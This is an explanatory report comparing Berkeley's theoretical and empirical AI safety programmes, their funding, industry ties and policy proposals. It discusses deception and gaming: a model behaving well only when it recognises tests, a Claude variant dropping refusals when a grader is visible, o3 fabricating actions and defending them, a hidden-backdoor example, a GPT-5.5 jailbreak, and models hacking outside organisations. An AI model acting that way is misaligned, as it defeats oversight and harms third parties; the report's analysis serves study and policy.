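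In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gives current systems a weight of 4, complex systems 3, thought experiments 2 and humans 0.3. He thinks most people overlook complex systems. He considers it defensible to weight thought experiments twice as heavily as current systems, but not to weight either five times as heavily as the other. One reader objected that the weights mean little without a specific question, because future systems will resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that it is better to discuss specific disagreements, but thought the numbers could reveal strong differences that people had left unstated.

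Steinhardt's largest disagreement with the Philosophy approach is about how far experimental findings generalise. Researchers discovered in 2013 that small changes to an input could fool a neural network, and as far as he knew in 2022, every network since had the same weakness, despite major changes in how developers trained them. He also points to biologists whose discoveries about viruses that infect bacteria applied to much more complex organisms. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because those biologists could check their findings against plants and animals that already existed, while AI researchers cannot yet check theirs against future systems.

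Steinhardt's example of how to combine theory and measurement is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago from layers of uranium. With 56 layers the reactor would have done nothing, but with 57 and no supervision it would have consumed itself within two hours and killed everyone nearby. Fermi knew from theory and careful monitoring where the threshold was, and he had cadmium rods to slow the reaction. Steinhardt wrote that AI researchers had neither Fermi's understanding of the risk nor his ability to measure it continuously. He therefore also wants theory, but to predict where danger begins, whereas Russell wants a proof that a system will stay safe.

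### A model that behaves well whenever someone tests it

Steinhardt uses a thought experiment to explain how a model could pass every test and still be dangerous. In it, a model has a goal that differs from the one its developers reward, can plan far ahead and knows that it is in training. If the model pursues its own goal, training will change that goal. If it does what the developers reward, training has nothing to correct, so the model keeps its goal and can pursue it after release. Waiting might give it millions of chances to act on its goal instead of ten.

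Steinhardt at first found this story implausible, because models at the time were bad at long-term planning and at understanding their own training. But both abilities are useful for many tasks, so he thought they could emerge as models grew. He still thought events were more likely to differ from the story in many details than to follow it exactly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) also argues that future general AI could learn to act deceptively if developers train it like today's most capable models. Chan was at Berkeley, and CHAI's 2023 report lists the paper among its students' work, so researchers in both programmes take this possibility seriously.

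Repeated testing can give false confidence about such a model. Suppose it would misbehave in one ordinary conversation in 100, but recognises 999 of every 1,000 tests and behaves perfectly in those. There is about a 90 per cent chance that it will never misbehave in 10,000 tests. The 3/N rule would then suggest a failure rate below 0.03 per cent, when the true rate is 1 per cent. More tests of the same kind would only narrow the estimate towards 0.001 per cent. The rule fails here because it assumes that tests resemble ordinary use, and this model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

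Recent evidence suggests that signs of grading can change what a model does. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on badly designed graded tasks, and it stopped refusing dangerous requests when it could see a grader. Unlike the model in Steinhardt's story, this one behaved worse when it could see that it was being graded. The result comes from one model with unusual training, and a learned habit of satisfying graders could explain it without any long-term plan. But a team that tested the model only without a visible grader would have missed the problem.

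Experimenters can respond by making tests harder to distinguish from real use, monitoring models after release, or examining their activations. But Steinhardt accepts that a deceptive system much more intelligent than people might alter its internal representations to defeat interpretability tools. He thinks people would already be in deep trouble by then, so the aim should be to keep training from producing such a system. This requires experiments on weaker models to reveal a tendency to deceive before any model can hide it.

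A proof could still provide protection at that stage, because it does not depend on how the model behaved in tests. For example, a company might use a model with a hidden goal to translate an old program from C into Rust, a task that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. The verifier would accept the translation only with a proof that the new program does the same as the old one on every permitted input and contains none of a specified list of security flaws. If the model hid a backdoor that opened on a particular date, the translation would fail the check. The proof would rely on the assumptions that the old program did what the company wanted, that the list covered every flaw that mattered, and that the hardware worked as described. The last assumption can fail, since attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of their chips.

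Medical advice would require far more. For a diagnostic system, Dalrymple and colleagues call for a model of the human body and the patient's environment, and a specification that demands precise diagnoses and effective treatment. That specification defines what the system should achieve, but not how a verifier could check it for a particular patient. A company that suspected a model of hiding its goals could therefore still use it to translate code, but would have no comparable guarantee if it used the model to treat patients.

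## Funding, computing power and relations with AI companies

Theoretical work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, such as proving a theorem about an off switch, takes little more than researchers' time. The empirical groups' experiments, such as training networks of many sizes to find out when they start hacking their rewards, also take a lot of computing power. Despite these different needs, one philanthropic organisation has paid for a large part of both programmes.

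### One funder for both programmes

Open Philanthropy makes grants in areas ranging from global health to catastrophic risks. Much of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The organisation now calls itself Coefficient Giving, as *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) notes in its list of supporters.

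In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI. Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, so the grant covered only part of his plans. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, but most of that money was already committed or soon would be. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result. It knew of no other funder likely to give the centre much soon. It also understood that Russell would not announce the centre without substantial new money, so CHAI would probably not have opened in 2016 without this grant.

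The research topics listed for the centre were close to its later agenda, and included learning values from text and video and handling goals that depend on words such as "health" and "death", which a machine can only partly define. But Open Philanthropy funded the centre mostly to build a field. It expected a well-funded centre at a major university to draw in new researchers and give AI safety a secure place within machine learning. It also considered Russell more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. None of these reasons depends on assistance games being the right approach. Open Philanthropy was cautious about the outcome, giving a 50 per cent chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation.

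Some of CHAI's money has gone through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that provides free services to university groups. Andrew Critch, who has also been a research scientist at CHAI, founded BERI in 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help, as Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) explains. BERI could hire a web developer or an illustrator for CHAI without going through the university.

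The table lists Open Philanthropy's main grants to CHAI, to members of its founding team and to the empirical groups.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | CHAI | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Launching the centre |
| July 2017 | BERI, for CHAI | $403,890 | – | Contractors, part-time staff and BERI's core staff |
| October 2017 | Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan | $1,450,016 | 4 years | Misspecified objectives in robots |
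| November 2018 | Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar | $1,145,000 | 3 years | Robustness and interpretability |
| January 2019 | BERI, for CHAI | $250,000 | – | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | CHAI | $200,000 | 2 years | Graduate students and postdocs |
| November 2019 | BERI, for CHAI | $705,000 | 2 years | Machine learning researchers and general support |
| December 2019 | Steinhardt | $1,111,000 | 3 years | Students |
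| January 2021 | CHAI | $11,955,246 | 5 years | Research and student training |
| About 2021 | Song | $330,000 | 3 years | Adversarial robustness |
| August 2021 | Steinhardt | $53,983 | 2 years | A course on forecasting |
| February 2022 | BERI, for CHAI | $1,126,160 | – | A computing cluster |
| March 2022 | Hofvarpnir Studios, for Steinhardt's lab | $1,443,540 | 3 years | A computing cluster, shared with CHAI |
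| After February 2022 | BERI, for CHAI | $500,000 | 2 years | Interns' stipends, software and computing |
| February 2025 | Dragan's lab | $775,000 | – | AI agents that work with and around people |
| May 2025 | Steinhardt | $2,587,634 | 3 years | Computing |
| Undated | Steinhardt | $100,000 | – | Running the lab |

Grants to CHAI total about $20.7 million and grants for Steinhardt's work about $5.3 million, including money that went through BERI. CHAI is also much bigger, with researchers at several universities, whereas Steinhardt runs one lab, so the totals are weak evidence about which agenda the funder preferred.

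Open Philanthropy supported Song's research on adversarial robustness as a way to make AI safer. It also gave $330,000 to David Wagner, another Berkeley computer security researcher, for work on the same subject. Song's group also works on cryptography, networks and blockchains, and a single robustness grant is little evidence of how she funds that work.

### Students and computers

About $4.0 million of the $5.3 million for Steinhardt's work, roughly three-quarters, was for computing. CHAI's one grant specifically for a computing cluster was about 5 per cent of its total, although its general grants could also have paid for some computing.

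CHAI's largest grants went to the centre as a whole and lasted five years, about as long as a doctorate. This lets a director take on students whose theoretical work may produce no results for several years. The 2021 grant, described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2021), was worth about $2.4 million a year. Divided among the 30 or so graduate and postdoctoral researchers CHAI had in 2022, that would be about $80,000 each, before paying anyone else. A smaller grant, described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2019), was also for graduate students and postdocs.

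Steinhardt's first large grant also paid for students, who could work on robustness, value learning and aggregating preferences, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2019). The last two topics are central to CHAI's agenda. Conversely, Abbeel belonged to CHAI's founding team, but his grant with Tamar was for studying robustness and interpretability, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* (2018). Dragan and Levine, a Berkeley robotics researcher, planned to investigate how a misspecified objective can make robots misbehave in subtle or obvious ways, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017). More than four years later, Steinhardt published his own experiments on misspecified rewards with Pan and Bhatia. It would be hard to sort the recipients into two camps from these grant descriptions alone.

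The later grants to Steinhardt were more specific about what he could buy, but left the choice of topic open. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) lets his lab and other Berkeley researchers use the computing for any research related to AI safety. His smaller grants were tied more closely to particular activities. Open Philanthropy helped pay the lab's running costs, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Course Development Support (Jacob Steinhardt)* (2021) funds a course on forecasting. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $100,000 to work with his lab on developing a benchmark of how well language models forecast.

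University researchers increasingly need computing power. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, says that many researchers outside industry can't do advanced safety work because large models are expensive to run. It offers them free use of a cluster of 256 A100 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that developers use to train most neural networks. It refers applicants to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, an agenda that Hendrycks wrote with Steinhardt and others, for topics it would like to support, so the free computing can also draw researchers to that agenda.

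Steinhardt's 2025 grant provides about $860,000 a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would keep about 49 GPUs running continuously. Actual prices vary with the chip and with whether a lab rents or buys, but at any plausible price the grant could not pay for training a frontier model from scratch. Laidlaw and colleagues chose their Minecraft game with this kind of limit in mind.

CHAI is known for theory, but it also needs engineers and computers for work like the attack on the Go program KataGo, which took a lot of computing power. After talking to professors and students, Open Philanthropy concluded that the centre could make more progress with more engineering support, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* (2019). It paid the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) to hire engineers. Later that year, it gave BERI another $705,000, partly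 for machine learning researchers, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration* (2019).

### After CHAI's 2021 grant

CHAI received two more grants through BERI after its 2021 renewal. Good Ventures describes the first as funding for the centre's own computing cluster and a part-time administrator to help run it. The second, from Open Philanthropy, supported interns. In March 2022, Open Philanthropy also paid Hofvarpnir Studios to build and maintain a cluster for Steinhardt's lab. According to Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* (2022), CHAI's researchers would also use it, so the two programmes have shared both machines and a funder.

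As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of Berkeley grants included no direct grant to CHAI after 2021. The 2021 grant ran for five years, until around January 2026. CHAI was still operating in September 2026, with 21 graduate students, compared with roughly 25 doctoral students in 2022.

CHAI has had other donors, and in 2022 Russell described gifts from organisations and individuals as the centre's main support. The Future of Life Institute gave BERI $365,000 in 2024 for its work with CHAI, according to the tax filings collected in Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. By July 2022, BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, which was more than twice what Open Philanthropy had given it. BERI helps many university groups, so not all of that money was for CHAI.

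Members of CHAI can also raise money separately. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* (2025) describes a gift of $775,000 to Dragan's lab, which studies how AI agents can work with and around people. Steinhardt's Schmidt Sciences fellowship also went to him rather than to a centre. These grants let individual labs continue if a larger centre runs short of money, but they are less suited to sustaining a shared research programme.

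### People who move between Berkeley and the companies

Judging by their members' careers, the empirical groups don't seem closer to AI companies than CHAI is, even though Steinhardt studies the systems that these companies build and Russell wants a different kind.

Steinhardt was a postdoctoral researcher at OpenAI, according to his biography from LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety organisation. Schmidt Sciences notes that he also once worked for Open Philanthropy, which has given him grants as well. Collin Burns, who led the work on Contrast-Consistent Search in Steinhardt's group, later joined OpenAI. Hendrycks now directs a nonprofit, but in 2023 he also became an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI.

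CHAI's closest tie to an AI company is through Dragan, who began leading Google DeepMind's work on AI safety and alignment in 2024 and continued to lead her lab at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's description of its 2025 gift doesn't mention her role at the company.

According to Russell's 2022 report, six CHAI students completed doctorates between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. Four took jobs at universities, Rohin Shah joined DeepMind, and one went to Cruise, which was developing self-driving cars. One of CHAI's research engineers also joined Google Research. Six people over 18 months are too few to establish a pattern, and the report predates ChatGPT, after which AI companies expanded quickly.

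The same report lists papers that CHAI's researchers wrote with company employees, including one with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, one with Noam Brown, who was then at Facebook, and one with Katja Hofmann of Microsoft Research. Companies also sponsor the Berkeley AI Research Lab, which includes both CHAI and Steinhardt. Sponsoring a large lab gives a company some contact with the lab's students, but less influence over any one group's research than funding that group directly.

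Russell has kept criticising companies despite these ties to industry. In the 2022 report, he wrote that social media firms were struggling with "piecemeal solutions with mixed results" because their systems pursue a fixed objective. In March 2023, he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. But most of these ties belong to his colleagues and former students, so his example is weaker evidence of what someone paid by a company would feel able to say.

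### Berkeley's tests in the companies' announcements

The empirical groups have probably influenced companies more through benchmarks than through hiring. Hendrycks, Burns, Song, Steinhardt and colleagues released Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) in 2020. It has four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it reported 86.4 per cent and featured the score prominently among its results. Steinhardt's LawZero biography describes MMLU as the most common benchmark of AI capabilities. That was accurate for several years, but the test is now poor at distinguishing the best models because they answer most of the questions correctly.

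Companies have used Song's CyberGym in much the same way. TrendAI, for example, announced its record score on the benchmark. Researchers choose what their benchmarks measure, but they don't control how companies run them or present the results.

A widely used benchmark may also speed up the progress that worries the safety researchers who made it. MMLU measures capability and gives competing companies a common target, and a higher score can attract customers without making the model any safer. The best defence of such benchmarks is that people need to know how capable models are before they can prepare for them, and MMLU revealed unexpectedly fast progress in Steinhardt's forecasting contest. This defence is stronger for CyberGym, because a high score on it is itself a warning about what attackers might do.

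CHAI has produced nothing that companies have adopted as widely as MMLU. Companies could score a finished model on MMLU in an afternoon, but adopting assistance games would mean changing how they train models. The difference in uptake therefore reflects how much companies would have to do to use each side's ideas, as well as how useful those ideas are.

### Transluce and access to new models

Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, who had studied interpretability at MIT, launched Transluce in October 2024. A separate organisation can hire full-time engineers and work to a company's release schedule more easily than a university lab.

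Close relations with a company can allow outsiders to find a serious fault in a new model and report it publicly around the time people begin using it. In April 2025, for example, Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed to have done things it couldn't do, such as running code on a laptop, and when questioned it tended to defend the claim with more fabrications.

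Those tests involved only conversations with o3, but Transluce's tools for explaining activations need access to a network's internals, which users of a closed model don't have. Huang and colleagues could study Llama in this way because Meta had released its weights. They would need the developer's cooperation to do the same with a leading closed model. CHAI's theorists, by contrast, don't need a company's permission to analyse the off-switch game.

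Theoretical work can also benefit from access to companies. Russell's 2022 list includes *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021) by Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt. It addresses Russell's own example of a badly chosen objective, engagement on social media. The method uses several kinds of behaviour to estimate how much people value what they are shown, instead of treating engagement as the goal. Belli worked at Twitter, and the team tried the method there with millions of users, a test that a simulation at Berkeley could not have replaced.

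### What closeness might do to independence

A company that grants early access can refuse it next time. An evaluator who wants to test the next model therefore has a reason to phrase criticism gently, or to delay it. The o3 report is evidence that evaluators don't always do this, but outsiders can't tell from it how often they do, because outsiders never learn about findings that evaluators left out.

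Hiring by AI companies may be a larger problem. A safety researcher inside a company can work on its most capable models, but the company decides what that researcher may publish. Shah's experience at Google DeepMind is mildly reassuring, because he and his colleagues there published a careful and useful criticism of Contrast-Consistent Search. But that method came from Steinhardt's academic lab, and a similar paper about a flaw in one of Google's own products would be a harder test of the company's willingness to let its researchers publish. Each move to a company also leaves universities with one fewer person who can check that company's claims without being paid by it.

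Philanthropic grants aren't direct payments from AI companies, but the donors may have invested in one. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor. The other investors included Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-founded Schmidt Sciences. All three have also supported CHAI, BERI or Steinhardt through their philanthropy. This doesn't establish that any of them influenced a research finding. CHAI's first grant came years before Anthropic existed, and donors who worry about AI may invest in a company because they hope to make it more careful. But donors' investments, like researchers' employers, are relevant to whether Berkeley's researchers are independent of the companies.

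Relying on a few donors is a problem. A funder that supports both programmes has less reason to favour one of them, but both could lose money at once if its priorities change. The Future of Life Institute, which has funded Russell and later CHAI, also campaigns on AI policy and organised the 2023 letter that he signed. Russell had held similar views for years, so the institute probably supports him because they agree. Even so, researchers who disagree with the main donors are at a disadvantage.

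Having their own computing power gives university researchers one form of independence that doesn't rely on anyone's continued goodwill. They can deliberately train a model on a faulty reward, examine everything inside it and publish whatever they find. At present they can do this only with models far smaller than the companies' best, and the companies are in the best position to check whether the results apply to larger models.

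## What each side asks of governments

Governments can make a company open its largest models to outsiders or stop it from releasing one, which a university laboratory can't do. Russell wants governments to require developers to show a regulator that a system is safe before anyone can use it. Song has asked governments to collect evidence first, and to hold back from costly, hard-to-reverse laws until the evidence for a risk is strong. If nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, Russell would keep it off the market, while Song's standard would not yet justify a ban.

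### Russell's meetings, letters and testimony

In CHAI's 2023 report, Russell listed his dealings with governments over the previous months, including a British Foreign Office consultation on existential risk, a meeting at 10 Downing Street, talks with the staff of three US senators, and several meetings in Beijing. Seven entries concern autonomous weapons, and six are for meetings with American officials, legislators or their staff. The list is good evidence that he had access to governments, but little evidence of whether he influenced them.

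The report makes one claim of influence, calling Russell's involvement "instrumental" in getting the EU's AI Act to treat recommender systems, the programs that choose what social media users see, as high-risk. Russell had advised both the early drafters and members of the European Parliament, and the Parliament backed that classification in 2023. But the Act adopted in 2024 left social media recommenders off its high-risk list.

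The open letter that Russell signed in March 2023 also asked governments to impose the six-month pause if the AI labs did not quickly agree to it. The labs did not pause. In July, when a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, again asked for a legal power to pause development. Russell testified at that hearing but did not propose a pause.

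Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, argued that governments already regulate nuclear power, aircraft, medicines and even sandwiches on one principle. The provider must show that the product meets stated safety criteria before selling it, and if the provider can't, "so be it." He proposed several measures:

- Governments would license AI providers and register their hardware, their software and possibly their large training runs.
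- A provider would have to withdraw a system that copied itself, broke into other computers, defamed real people or gave guidance on making chemical or biological weapons.
- Every system would need an effective means of shutting down all its copies.
- A new federal agency would write the detailed rules, because the technology changes too fast for Congress. The EU had to add a whole section to its draft Act when large language models appeared.
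- Eventually, computers would refuse to run any software that did not carry a proof of its own safety.

To show that licensing need not be onerous, Russell pointed out that an American restaurant needs about ten permits, yet about 50,000 new restaurants open each year. The comparison answers the complaint about paperwork but not the harder problem of defining what is safe. Restaurant inspectors know what a safe kitchen looks like, whereas Russell admitted that nobody can yet write a criterion that would ban only the systems that threaten human existence. He also didn't ask governments to impose CHAI's own design, assistance games, which he wrote in a footnote were far too undeveloped to serve as a required template.

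To get around the missing criterion, he lists things a system must never do, which he calls red lines. In a second submission that December, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) asked not only for withdrawal after a violation but also for developers to have to prove before release that a system would not copy itself, break into computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. He also wanted every copy of an open-source model to have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down.

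Taken literally, this would ban every general chatbot now on sale. Whether a sentence defames someone depends on facts about that person, and a proof about a neural network can't establish those facts. The rule against a system copying itself is more promising, because engineers can block some of the ways of doing this from outside the network. Russell also expected the rules to have the useful side effect of making developers fund research into predictable systems, since they would otherwise have nothing to sell.

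He has since pursued the same aims internationally. He was the first president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its opening conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI in the same city. That September, CHAI helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026.

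### Song's and Steinhardt's case for evidence

In September 2024, Song and 16 other researchers set out the alternative in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. They feared that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They also wanted research to measure marginal risk, meaning how much danger an AI model adds beyond that from existing tools such as search engines. For example, if a novice could find a chatbot's instructions for making a toxin by searching the web for an hour, a law aimed at chatbots would prevent little harm.

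Bommasani and colleagues suggested that governments could, in the meantime, set up a register of capable models, seek more disclosure from developers, and build an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible findings to policy responses in advance. People who disagree about whether AI will make large cyberattacks easier could still agree on what a government should do if it does.

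By July 2025, the same 17 people and three others had made more specific requests. They said governments should require major companies to tell the public about their safety practices, and should protect researchers who test models in good faith from legal action. They also said outside testers should state who paid them and how much access they had.

Steinhardt has concentrated on who tests AI systems. In the letter that launched Transluce, he and Sarah Schwettmann argued that companies can't be the main judges of their own systems' safety, because their commercial interests conflict with that role. Transluce would release its tools openly and try them on public models, so other experts could find the flaws. It would then help companies and governments bring their private assessments up to the same standard. They didn't call for a law in the letter, though their plan assumes that companies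 will give outsiders access.

One reader objected that developers would tune their models to any test they could see. A tester who kept the test private and ran it as a service would at least know how many attempts each company had made. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers and is a partner of the US government's testing centre, takes this view. It built a set of 600 chemistry questions with the centre and withheld them from developers, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Transluce's openness makes more sense for methods than for questions, because researchers can publish a way of reading a model's activations and still keep secret the prompts they will use it on.

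### Hendrycks after Berkeley

Hendrycks finished his doctorate in 2022, and his policy work belongs to the Center for AI Safety, not to Berkeley. In a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, the centre called the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russell and Song signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing was easier for the company heads because the statement didn't include any specific demands.

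The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. Under the final version, the developer would have judged that risk itself, subject to yearly audits and to lawsuits by the state's attorney general. Russell supported the bill even though it didn't require an agency to approve releases, which made it considerably weaker than what he had asked of the US Senate.

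Song and her co-authors took no side on SB 1047, but they cited the argument over it as a sign that researchers did not agree on the evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill five days later, on 29 September.

How a Berkeley researcher studies AI is a poor guide to what they want from legislators. Hendrycks spent his doctorate measuring how models fail, but he and Russell were on the same side of this bill. Emma Pierson, now on CHAI's faculty, signed both of the statements on evidence that Song signed.

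### Who should bear the burden

The argument for Russell's rule is that a developer can produce evidence of safety at a lower cost than anyone else, because it has the model, the test results and the profits. It will produce that evidence if it can't sell the model otherwise. If regulators have to prove danger instead, the developer gains by not looking for it. Waiting for proof of harm is also a bad policy when the harm could be irreversible.

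Song's side can answer that a burden of proof is useless without a standard of proof. A regulator without one must either refuse every model, which would deny people any benefits of the safe ones, or approve whatever looks convincing, which large companies are good at producing. Early rules can also regulate the wrong things. Bommasani and colleagues noted that American and European policies used computing power to decide which models to cover, with no solid evidence for the thresholds they chose.

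*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to the call for evidence by arguing that evidence is missing largely because no law makes companies produce it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now at MIT, helped found CHAI's theory as lead author of the assistance-game paper. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers advise firms against writing down dangers because the documents could help the other side in court. A clean record can also mislead, as the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

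Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with a system, from process rules, which govern how the developer works. A ban on releasing certain models is a substantive rule, and a duty to register them is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to introduce registration quickly, because registration would supply the missing evidence and its worst likely result is some unnecessary paperwork. They list 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government institute for AI.

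Casper and colleagues also worry about how people use the demand for evidence. Newsom's veto message called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", and tobacco companies had once delayed regulation by asking for more research. They criticised five of the 17 authors for not disclosing ties to companies that AI laws might affect. Song was not one of the five, but the group's fuller disclosures in 2025 listed her ties to Oasis Labs and Virtue AI. These ties don't refute the argument, but they are a reason to check it carefully.

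The two sides now disagree little about process rules. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested a register from the start, and in 2025 Song's group acknowledged the tobacco precedent and asked for mandatory disclosure. The two sides still disagree about whether a government should block a release based on what it knows now.

### One licence condition

A licence condition might allow a model that can carry out cyberattacks to go on sale only if its safeguards stop the public from using it for them. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows the kind of case such a condition would have to cover. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem. The institute could not properly test the final safeguards, but OpenAI was entitled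 to release the model and did so.

The table compares three ways of writing the condition. The first follows Russell, the second is a pure process rule, and the third uses a response agreed in advance, as in the blueprint that Song's group proposed. The 100-hour figure is invented for illustration.

| What testers report about the final version | Developer must show safety | Developer must allow tests and publish results | Response agreed in advance |
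|---|---|---|---|
| They got round the safeguards | No release | Release allowed | No release |
| They tried for 100 hours and failed | Release only if the regulator thinks this is enough | Release allowed | Release allowed |
| They could not test it properly | No release | Release waits for the test | Release waits for the test |

GPT-5.5 belongs in the bottom row, where all three versions would have delayed it. A government could therefore have closed this gap without settling the larger argument.

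The process rule does worst in the top row, because the model would still be on sale even though everyone would know that the safeguards had failed. Publicity might shame the company into waiting, but criminals would also learn from it that the model was worth attacking.

Russell's rule is hard to apply to the middle row. A hundred hours of failed attacks can't prove that no attack exists, as the later defeats of the retrained KataGo showed. A regulator who accepts 100 hours is in practice applying the third version, while one who requires proof is in effect banning the product, because nobody can supply that proof. Russell would accept a ban on a sufficiently dangerous model, and he may be right to, but regulators would still need evidence to decide which models are that dangerous.

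The third version looks the most workable, but it depends heavily on the tests. Someone has to choose the number of hours and the skill of the testers, with little more evidence than lawmakers had for their computing thresholds. Open Philanthropy has warned that tests of dangerous capabilities are not on track to play the role people expect. Results can change with the prompts and tools testers use, and outside testers already have trouble getting access. If a test missed a dangerous ability, it would not trigger the agreed response.

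### The paper that both sides signed

Russell and Song had already endorsed a rule of this third kind together in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, which appeared in *Science* in May 2024 with 25 authors. Three other Berkeley professors were also co-authors: Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, from CHAI's founding team, and Trevor Darrell, who works on computer vision.

They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They said governments should require registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and give outside auditors access to models from early in development. Developers would have to make the case that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and relax if progress slowed.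 For exceptionally capable future models, governments should be ready to license development and to halt it.

Song therefore accepted a burden of proof on developers four months before she and her colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence. The positions are compatible if reaching a dangerous capability counts as the evidence. The paper left the hardest questions open: exactly which capabilities should trigger which rules, and who would decide that a model had them. Russell and Song also both helped write the Singapore research priorities of 2025.

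### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) responded in *Fortune* that the companies should not be "allowed to grade their own homework." Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins, was a CHAI affiliate in 2023, and Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit. They argued that the public knew of the failures only because the companies chose to reveal them, and that no independent body could have discovered the incidents or required disclosure. Victims can sometimes discover and report incidents themselves. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had entered, reported the break-in before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

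A bill from the US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would give the government more insight into the most advanced models and build up a sector of independent verification organisations. An opinion piece supporting the bill, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, names Transluce among a few small groups that "survive on whatever access they can negotiate." The plan in Transluce's founding letter relied on partnerships with companies. Two years later, part of the case for a legal right of access is that those partnerships guarantee little.

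OpenAI has since offered a partnership of this kind, signing agreements on 16 November 2026 with Transluce and three other assessors. They will receive some of the internal material that OpenAI's own researchers use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that this is less than the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman had promised them. The published terms for one assessor, Apollo Research, let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell its staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms are better than no disclosure, but they depend on OpenAI's agreement, and it could decline to renew them.

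Congress could replace them with legal duties. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin saw signs after the November elections that large majorities might support whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and "kill switches". The first two are on Casper and colleagues' list of process rules, and the third resembles the shutdown duty that Russell proposed in 2023. A strong standalone AI law would be much harder to pass, because overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

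## Papers, people and institutions the two share

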